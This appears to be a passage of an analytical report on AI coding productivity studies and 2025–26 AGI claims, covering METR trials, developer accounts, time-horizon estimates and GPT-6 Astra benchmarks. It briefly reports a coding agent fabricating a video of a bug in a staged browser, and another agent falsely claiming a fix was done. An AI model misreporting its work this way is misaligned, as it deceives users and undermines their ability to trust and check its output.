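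METR also warns against concluding that AI slows down most programmers. The same tools could save a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code. One developer, who was using Git hooks for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Vibe Coding* that AI brings gains on new code that shrink or reverse on mature code, and that this explains most of the disagreement between productivity studies. It would help reconcile METR's slowdown with field experiments in which developers completed 26% more tasks a week. The idea is plausible, but they acknowledge that no study in their review was designed to test it.

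The choice of tasks may also have made AI look worse. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. Withholding tasks was a much bigger problem the next time METR ran the experiment.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. In this trial, 57 developers, including ten from the first, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

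*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes people for presenting this as proof that AI makes developers 18% more productive. The estimate came from only ten developers, and both intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the data "an unreliable signal" of how much AI was helping.

The main reason was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to work without it on about half of their tasks, chosen by coin toss. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to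 accept the restriction.

The trial can miss gains when developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but saves no time on the other six. If the developer submits all six of the tasks that AI doesn't speed up but only one of the four that it does, the trial will find a much smaller saving than the true one. If AI is better at those four tasks a year later, and the developer won't submit any of them for fear of having to do them by hand, the trial will find no saving at all.

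| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a suitable task with AI | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Suitable tasks submitted | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| True saving on all ten tasks | 20% | 30% |
| Saving the trial finds | 7% | 0% |

The trial would show AI becoming less useful, precisely because it had become so useful that the developer would not give it up.

Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If they counted the time spent waiting, AI would have looked slower than it was. Developers also reported differences in the quality of the finished work, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

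METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considered its trial only very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right, because most of the trial's problems bias the estimated gain downward by an unknown amount.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI saved about 6% of developers' time across all tasks, and 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour. The highest estimate for any single developer was 25%. TFD then estimated an overall saving of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing from the experiment and that they resembled these more favourable cases. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large gain, but the result could still be too low if many of the missing tasks were like the 20-hour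 jobs that AI could supposedly do in two.

### Comparing two models on one task

One solution is to give everyone AI but vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

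Participants did not have to give up AI and could not choose an easier task. The experiment also measures the improvement from one model to another, which is closer to the capability trend than a comparison between AI and no AI. However, it used only one task, on which success was easy to measure. The gain could be much smaller in work where people spend most of their time deciding what to do or persuading colleagues to do it.

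### Faster work and more valuable work

While redesigning its trials, METR also ran its survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. Their median reported gain from AI was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. METR asked about value in several ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the employer would need to hire as a replacement.

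The gap between gains in speed and gains in value can be especially wide when the extra work is worth little. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on ordinary work that AI does not help with. In the remaining hour, an agent builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The researcher has done 27 hours' worth of work in eight, which is about 3.4 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of ordinary work, the day's work is worth nine ordinary hours instead of eight, a gain of about 13%. The researcher could sincerely report being more than three times as fast even if a manager saw little change.

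Kwa (2026) has seen this happen among his colleagues at METR. His examples include building a tool to draw all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He also suspects that people write more code partly because it has become more fun. Kwa reports that, among ten developers in the first trial who worked both with and without AI, tasks done with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines, but line counts don't measure how much of the code is useful.

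There are several reasons to think that even the survey's value figures are too high. METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the published work of two and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents could do. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

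These were the most extreme answers, so they show little about the typical respondent. But METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. METR thinks this is probably because the staff knew about the first trial and corrected for their optimism. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. Nobody measured the real gains, so we can't tell whose estimates were best.

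The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many of the other respondents came from METR's professional networks. When asked to put a price on their tools, the median respondent was willing to give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because it had to guess the salaries and partly because most of the benefit of an employee's work goes to the employer.

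### Other studies of felt and measured productivity

Other research fits the same pattern, though less closely. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants, which measured productivity and related outcomes in 187 different ways. They separated productivity results based on people's perceptions from those based on more objective measures, such as recorded times or changes to code.

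| | Positive | Negative | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived (90 results) | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Objective (77 results) | 55% | 14% | 31% |

The objective results were still more often positive than negative, so the benefits are not purely imagined. The gap does not directly measure how much people fool themselves, because the self-reported and objective results often came from different people doing different work. Some of the gap may come from the questionnaires. Someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity could mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse, and the researchers cannot tell which.

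A proper test of whether people misjudge how much AI helps them compares their estimates with measurements of the same people, on the same scale. METR knows of only one study that has done this, its own first trial. That trial is the best-known evidence that programmers overestimate AI's help, and it covered 16 people using the tools of early 2025.

Developers who judge their own productivity correctly can also misjudge its effect on their company. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. When firms used agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. A developer who finishes twice as many changes may not notice that a backlog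 is building up in review.

### From a misjudged speed-up to a misjudged trend

METR's first trial shows that people can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work at one moment. To find out whether they are also wrong about how fast that speedup is changing, you would need to compare their estimates with measurements again later, and the second trial was too compromised to provide that comparison.

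In the survey, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. That is a rise of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so the median respondent expected their gains to grow more slowly.

These figures are probably too high. In the first trial, tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed (119/80). If the survey's respondents exaggerated by that factor in both years, their real figures would be about 0.87 and 1.33. AI would have gone from slightly slowing them down to moderately speeding them up, but the growth would still be 54%. There is no good evidence on whether the exaggeration stayed constant, and the respondents were recalling 2025 a year later, which adds another source of error.

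Uplift also differs from capability. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from some of the trial's projects, but left out things such as documentation and important tests. These agents were much more capable than the models of a year or two earlier, but a developer who had to check and complete their work might still have been faster without them.

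This means steady progress can abruptly change how useful AI is. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and trying an agent first takes 20 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If the agent fails, the developer still has to do the whole job. At a success rate of 20%, the average time is 68 minutes, so the developer would be better off working by hand. At 40%, the average is 56 minutes, and at 60% it is 44. Each increase saves 12 minutes, but the first also makes the agent worth trying. A developer who kept careful records might suddenly start using agents for everything, even though the agents had improved steadily.

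Developers who overrated an earlier agent could underrate the progress made since then. Suppose that AI really did save the returning developers 18% of their time in the second trial, and that by then they judged the saving correctly. They had believed AI was saving them 20% in early 2025, so they would have felt no improvement. In fact, a job that took 100 minutes by hand would have gone from roughly 119 minutes with AI to 82.

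The 19% slowdown can mislead people in the same direction if they treat it as a lasting fact about AI, because it quickly went out of date as a measure of how useful AI is. The participant who had held back daunting tasks thought anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. That goes too far, because the trial remains the best evidence on how badly people can judge their own speed.

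## Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

By the end of 2025, many programmers believed coding agents had suddenly become much better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 the same month and GPT-5.2 soon afterwards. People ran these models in Claude Code and Codex, the two companies' coding agents, and within weeks some were saying that AGI had arrived. Unlike the audience for Devin's launch videos, they were using the agents themselves, often on code they knew well.

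### What users reported

In January, Willison (2026) called the new models an "inflection point". He thought they were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed an "invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. In one of his December projects, Codex with GPT-5.2 took four and a half hours to translate a program for reading web pages from Python into JavaScript. This task was verifiable because a comprehensive set of tests for such programs already existed.

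Karpathy's opinion changed within about two months. In October 2025 he was talking about the decade of the agent. On 26 December he wrote that anyone who had not kept up over the previous 30 days had a "deprecated worldview", according to SmarterX (2026). Willison (2026) reproduces a February post in which Karpathy said, with "a number of asterisks", that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He found that they could now get through large, long tasks without giving up or losing track.

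The first half of that claim is too strong. Pinna and colleagues studied records ending in July 2025, in which maintainers accepted 83% of the bug fixes that Codex proposed. Those fixes may have been much smaller than the jobs Karpathy had in mind, but Codex already worked well enough to produce them.

Jackson Kernion, who had been at Anthropic for more than four years, wrote that "Opus 4.5 is as much AGI as I ever hoped for". The next day he answered doubters by saying he had seen Claude Code write any software he wanted, reliably fix its own errors and follow instructions perfectly. These are all examples of programming, but AGI is supposed to cover most intellectual tasks. Kernion also worked for the company selling the model, and he was judging it against his own hopes, which nobody else can check.

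SmarterX also quotes Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, who said that Claude Code had generated in an hour what her team had built over the previous year. She mentioned that the team had several options and did not all agree, so they probably spent some of the year choosing a design. That work was already done when she described the problem to Claude Code. Elon Musk replied to another enthusiast that "we have entered the singularity", and a few weeks later he said much the same about Moltbook.

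Some of the converts had been sceptics. Max Woolf, a programmer, said that Opus 4.5 and its successors repeatedly did jobs correctly that would have taken him months. Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, wrote that he would once have charged $350,000 for a data conversion he had just done for a friend. The work would have cost that much under the old way of working, but the friend might never have paid even a tenth of it. Respondents to METR's survey had the same difficulty valuing work that AI had made cheap.

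### The 15-year-old bug

In *AGI Happened on January 16, 2026*, Scott Shambaugh describes his experience in enough detail to examine it. He helps maintain a plotting library with more than a billion downloads a year. Its three-dimensional scatter plots had not worked on a logarithmic scale for 15 years. Shambaugh had once spent a full day on the bug and thought fixing it would take at least another week.

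Shambaugh told Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, what he knew about the problem, had it make a plan and let it work. After 20 minutes it wrongly reported that it had fixed the bug. Shambaugh looked at the plot and replied that some of the transformations were still missing. After four or five rounds like this, 50 minutes in all, the plots were correct. The bug came partly from a distant piece of code that was already stretching the data in two dimensions, which he thought would have taken him a very long time to find. He then spent several hours debugging and tidying before the fix was good enough to submit.

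Shambaugh called this intelligence "by any metric that matters", while acknowledging that models still need steering and make things up. His experience is good evidence that Opus 4.5 could do difficult work. Even with the tidying, it saved him days if his estimate was right. Everyone else who had tried to fix the bug had also failed, but it was easier than its age suggests, because Shambaugh, who knew the 3D code well, had spent one day on it and then put it off for years.

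A day plus a week is roughly 50 hours of work. If METR's curve for Opus 4.5 holds for tasks that long, the model would complete about one in five of them on its own. This extrapolation is shaky because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, but it suggests that Shambaugh's success was not far out of line with the measurements. He also helped the model by checking every plot, and people are more likely to write about AI's successes than its failures.

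### Two weeks with Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 came out on 5 February 2026. A little over two weeks later, someone who used them every day to write code declared that AGI was here. The writer based this claim on four abilities they would probably have listed in 2018 if asked what AGI could do: reasoning, planning, achieving goals and making a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do.

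The writer thought the models clearly had the first three and that only the fourth was debatable, since they could not make a peanut butter sandwich. That limitation seemed to come from the equipment around the models, and a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics might remove it. The writer therefore called the models a minimum viable AGI. The main evidence was that they could take on more coding work than a junior engineer.

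This claim was easier to discuss than Cowen's because it came with criteria, but three of them set no minimum level of performance. AutoGPT could already make plans and pursue goals in 2023, though it did both badly. The fourth criterion requires only a meaningful attempt, which is much easier than success.

The sandwich may also be a harder problem than the writer thought. METR's January note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly older model, a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR attributes the short horizons on operating a computer by sight partly to poor perception, which is a weakness of the model itself. People in Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment expected an AI's abilities in different subjects to be more closely correlated than they were. Someone who judges an AI's general intelligence by its coding may be making the same mistake.

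### The developer who saw no change

One developer who went back to coding that winter, however, noticed almost no improvement since August. The developer asked Opus 4.5 to build a note-taking app from scratch. It failed both when the developer first wrote a detailed specification and plan with it and when the developer gave it a short list of features and left the rest to it. The model could add modest features, but only with constant correction, and its own tests missed bugs.

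The developer suspected that enthusiasts were using agents for a narrow range of tasks, while people with worse results blamed their own lack of skill and kept quiet. The Copilot users whom Seymour and colleagues interviewed did often blame their own prompts. After the developer had taken a break from coding, other people's stories would make a huge leap seem real, but coding again would make AGI seem further away than ever.

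Another developer, who worked on a codebase of a million lines, replied that Opus 4.5 was a vast improvement. This developer's private test for successive models was a real job, converting about 2,000 lines of tests from an old framework to a new one. Opus 4.5 managed it after a few early corrections. Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, took three times as long, made more mistakes along the way and left more bugs. For the first time, the developer found agents worth using for 80% to 90% of changes to the code.

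This is better evidence about the trend than most of the winter's stories because the developer gave both models the same task. But it was only one task, and it suited AI unusually well because the old tests specified exactly what the new ones should do. The two developers largely agreed. Both thought agents were good at converting existing code, and neither would have left Opus 4.5 to work unsupervised.

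Users also have different standards. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu looked into why some people thought AI was wonderful at writing software tests and found that they had previously done almost no testing. Everyone Luu had talked to who cared about testing thought the tests AI writes by default ranged from marginally useful to worthless.

How reliable an agent seems also depends on how carefully the user checks its work. In mid-2025, Codex gave Luu a convincing video of a bug appearing after a particular code change. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video had been made in an artificial browser set up to fake it. A less suspicious user would have counted this as a success. Luu still found the experience so good overall that it led to heavier use of agents.

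### What the time horizon could show

METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published. GPT-5's horizon in August had been 2 hours 17 minutes. If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days from there, a model released in late November would have reached about 3 hours 20 minutes.

Opus 4.5 appeared to be above the trend, but the measurement was too rough to be sure. In METR's January note, one of the original time horizon paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the model's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The lower figure would have continued the old trend, while the higher one would have meant that horizons had grown almost three times as fast since GPT-5.

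*How to game the METR plot* attributes some of this uncertainty to METR having only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress took place. With so few tasks, the fitted curve can give odd results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

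Opus 4.5 had a much less impressive horizon at 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives it as 27 minutes, one minute longer than GPT-5's. Putting both models' horizons into METR's formula gives the following success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5 succeeds | Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 85% |
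| 2 hours | 53% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

These figures fit Willison's remark that harder problems had opened up. They fit less well with the common feeling that agents had become reliable, since the two models do equally well on short tasks. METR tried models in Claude Code and Codex and found no significant advantage over its own scaffold, so Claude Code itself may not have made the difference. Users may have been giving the new agents longer jobs and correcting them along the way, as Shambaugh did, while METR's agents work without such help.

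### Why the test was nearly saturated

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but it led her to raise her forecast for the end of the year.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails. Only 19 of the about 230 tasks in METR's suite were software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

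METR calculates the interval by drawing many random samples from its tasks and attempts and fitting the curve again to each one. If a sample leaves out several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task. The upper limit can therefore be 66 hours even though no task in the suite takes more than 30.

A few tasks also had a large effect on the central estimate. When METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' figures moved by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably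 genuine. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths would also lower the full-suite figure, to perhaps seven and a half hours, though METR was very unsure about the size of that correction.

If time horizons had kept doubling about every 135 days, as they did in 2025, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 7 hours. The apparent jump from 5 hours to 12 could therefore be mostly due to which tasks were in the suite. The 12-hour estimate could also be too low. Cotra notes that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, though the results were imperfect. Both were very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

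The long-run trend is more dependable than any of these single figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. It found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Even if the doubling time is constant, the doublings may not have been equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. The doubling from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 therefore probably required more improvement than a doubling from 5 minutes to 10. If so, the winter's models were a bigger advance than their position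 on METR's chart suggests.

### How steady progress can feel sudden

Willison's "invisible line" could explain why users felt a leap even if the models were improving steadily. Suppose that any single error ruins a task, and that each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Chance of error at each step | 5-step task succeeds | 20-step task succeeds | 100-step task succeeds |
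|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | almost never |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 94% | 78% | 28% |

On the 20-step task, success rises from 12% to 36%, 60% and 78% from one model to the next, with no large jump. But a programmer who delegates a type of job only when the agent will probably succeed would do all her 20-step jobs herself until the third model arrived, then hand them all over to the agent.

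Five-step jobs had already passed that point with the first model. Jobs with 100 steps would pass it after the error rate halved once more, which would raise their success rate to 53%. She could therefore experience several breakthroughs while the error rate fell at a constant pace.

An agent that catches and fixes half its errors improves as much as one that makes half as many, so better checking could also get it past the threshold.

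*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) describes something similar. Before Opus 4.5, Willison did not use Claude Code every day because he had to correct it so often that it wasn't clearly saving him time. Opus 4.5, the first inflection point, usually got his everyday problems right. He felt a second in the summer, when Claude Fable 5 could pursue a goal by brute force if he gave it the right tools, and a third in the autumn, when models became good at 3D modelling and making games. He could not decide whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth. Three or four inflection points in a year make more sense as different kinds of work becoming practical than as repeated changes in the speed of progress.

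The holidays also helped many people notice the change at once. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, points out that programmers who were normally too busy to experiment had a couple of weeks to try the new models. Shambaugh was among those who tried Opus 4.5 a few weeks late. Such delays may be why Ford dated the improvement to November and Karpathy to December. Willison also changed his account slightly, pairing Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 in January but with GPT-5.1 in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026).

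Some of the excitement did not last. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) admits to a short bout of "LLM psychosis" over the holidays, when he began wildly ambitious projects to see how far he could push the agents. One was a version of JavaScript that runs inside Python. It worked, but he later called it buggy, slow and insecure, and concluded that nobody needed it. He has quietly retired quite a few of the other projects.

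### Which claims held up

The claim that agents had become much more useful for programming has held up well. A year later, Willison still considered Opus 4.5 a turning point and doubted he would ever go back to typing most of his code. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a retrospective on a month of intensive use in late 2025, also reports that the change was obvious almost immediately, though its author consults for a hedge fund with a large stake in Anthropic.

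These accounts come from enthusiasts confirming their earlier impressions, so they would not be enough by themselves. But METR's second trial had problems because so many developers refused to work without AI, even though this meant giving up paid work. That is hard to explain if the tools were only pleasant to use.

The size of the gain is much less certain and probably varies a great deal. In *Lenny's Podcast* (2026), Willison says that he can work so fast with agents because of his engineering skills, which suggests that someone without those skills would gain less.

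Users who thought that progress had sped up were probably also right, although they couldn't have known it from their experience. They would have felt much the same leap if error rates had been falling steadily, and METR's tests were too close to saturation to show which had happened. Better evidence came in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate covers one company, and some of the speed-up could have come from Anthropic catching up with rivals.

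The claims about general intelligence have less support. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. In November 2026, METR added tasks that depend more on judgement, and models much newer than Opus 4.6 still struggled with some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

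Two weak results do not rule out AGI under every definition, and the writer who announced its arrival in February required only a meaningful attempt at most tasks. But Kernion, Shambaugh and that writer had mainly seen AI write software, where a failed test or a distorted plot often shows that an answer is wrong. They learned little from this about work in which mistakes are harder to spot.

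## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that the AGI era had begun

The programmers who announced AGI in the winter of 2025–26 had been using the agents they praised. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which most people outside the company could not yet use. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived.

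### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added, "I think we're there." OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, as Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

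Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said the previous model, Astra or the next one might be the one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. He was most impressed by Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse. He had wanted an AI that could do this since 2015, and said it had now "crossed the threshold for me". OpenAI's staff had used Astra to find security flaws in the company's own systems. Some of the instructions they had carefully written to help earlier models made Astra perform worse.

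Brockman therefore had real experience with the model, but his company was about to sell it, and outsiders could not examine the work he had seen.

When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack passage quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. Until April, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The two companies then agreed to continue the payments through 2030 regardless, according to Tech Trenches.

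In a short post on X, Huang said that "AGI has arrived." He said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, that it had taken four years to get from ChatGPT to Astra, and that 400,000 more chips were coming (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had deleted an earlier version that put the number of training chips at 300,000, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Huang did not mention using Astra or cite any test in the post.

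Huang's post adds nothing to the evidence about Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia, where he is chief executive, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre where OpenAI trained the model. It was also the second time that year he had announced the arrival of AGI. TechSpot (2026) reports that the first time, he cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, the software behind most of the accounts on Moltbook.

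Information Age reports that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he also suggested it was "sort of" here.

### What everyone else could see

On launch day, OpenAI gave Astra only to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT customers would get it over the coming days. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), reporters had received promotional material in advance. They also saw a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) called the interaction seamless but staged.

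Most people first learned about Astra from a demonstration, benchmark scores and Brockman's opinion. That publicity may still have influenced them when they used the model. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they had a better model rated it as more intelligent even after using it.

### A physicist's weekend

Mykola Maksymenko, a quantum physicist, told his team that month, "Guys, I think AGI is here." An AI agent had reproduced half a year of his PhD work in a weekend and found a bug he had missed, according to *A Quantum Physicist Told His Team 'I Think AGI Is Here.'* (Koetsier, 2026). Koetsier does not name the model, so it may not have been Astra. Maksymenko later called what he had seen "weak AGI".

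Maksymenko could judge the result well because he knew the work intimately and had his own answers to compare it with. The bug is especially good evidence, since the agent could not have found it by copying him. But repeating research is easier than doing it for the first time. A PhD student would spend much of the half-year on dead ends and on deciding what to try, while the agent was working on a problem that Maksymenko already knew had a solution. He also runs the technical side of Haiqu, a startup that sells an "agentic" system for quantum computing.

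Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra itself and was less impressed. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Maksymenko's experience was similar, since his agent also did something he had already done himself, but much faster. Maksymenko took the speed as a sign of AGI, while Goertzel was looking for originality.

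### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The most quoted benchmark result came from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles that first made o3 famous. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. It also compares the number of actions a player takes with the median for people who completed the same level, so an AI can't do well just by trying everything.

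ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with another that let the model keep more of its earlier work. A game requires many separate requests to the model. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other setup preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed conversations that grew too long.

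Memory seems to have been Astra's main difficulty. When the setup preserved its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every OpenAI effort setting. When it had only its notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Preserving the reasoning also cut the cost of the best run from about $26,000 to $19,000, because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

The harness, or scaffold, only preserved reasoning that Astra had produced, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. But the choice of setup matters when people compare models. OpenAI's launch post put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned the special setup only for Astra. The fairer comparison is probably 7.8% with 62.7%. Claude Fable 5, which Willison considered Astra's main competitor, had no published score.

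Even 62.7% was a remarkable result for a benchmark released in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% earlier in the year. Under the more generous setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games.

The three OpenAI scores look like a sudden leap, but they may reflect steadier progress:

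| Model | Score | Odds of success | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.0043 to 1 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.085 to 1 | 20-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 to 1 | 20-fold |

If we treat each score as a success rate, the odds are the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. Assuming all three models used the standard setup, the odds rose by the same factor at each step, although the first step added 7 percentage points and the second added 55. The capability index also uses odds, because its S-shaped curve becomes a straight line when scores are plotted as odds on a log scale. Lewis would object that we don't have to use that curve. But we don't have to use percentage points either, so the jump to 62.7% does not show that progress had sped up.

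### Large gains on some tests and small ones on others

Astra's improvement over the previous model varied enormously from test to test. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post, and the last column gives the best score it lists for a Claude model:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
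| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Artificial Analysis index (many benchmarks combined) | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Computer use had convinced Brockman, but on OSWorld Astra scored only 7 points more than Sol and 2 more than a Claude model. Its speed improved more. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. That speedup could reasonably make it seem like a useful tool rather than a curiosity, even though it did not complete the work much more often. If so, the threshold Brockman described was one of convenience, like the one many programmers had crossed the previous winter.

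On the combined index, Astra was level with its predecessor and below Claude Fable 5.1. It also seems wrong to conclude from that September score alone that almost nothing had happened, because an average over many tests can hide a large gain in a few areas. Looking only at a single famous test can make a gain seem more general than it is.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

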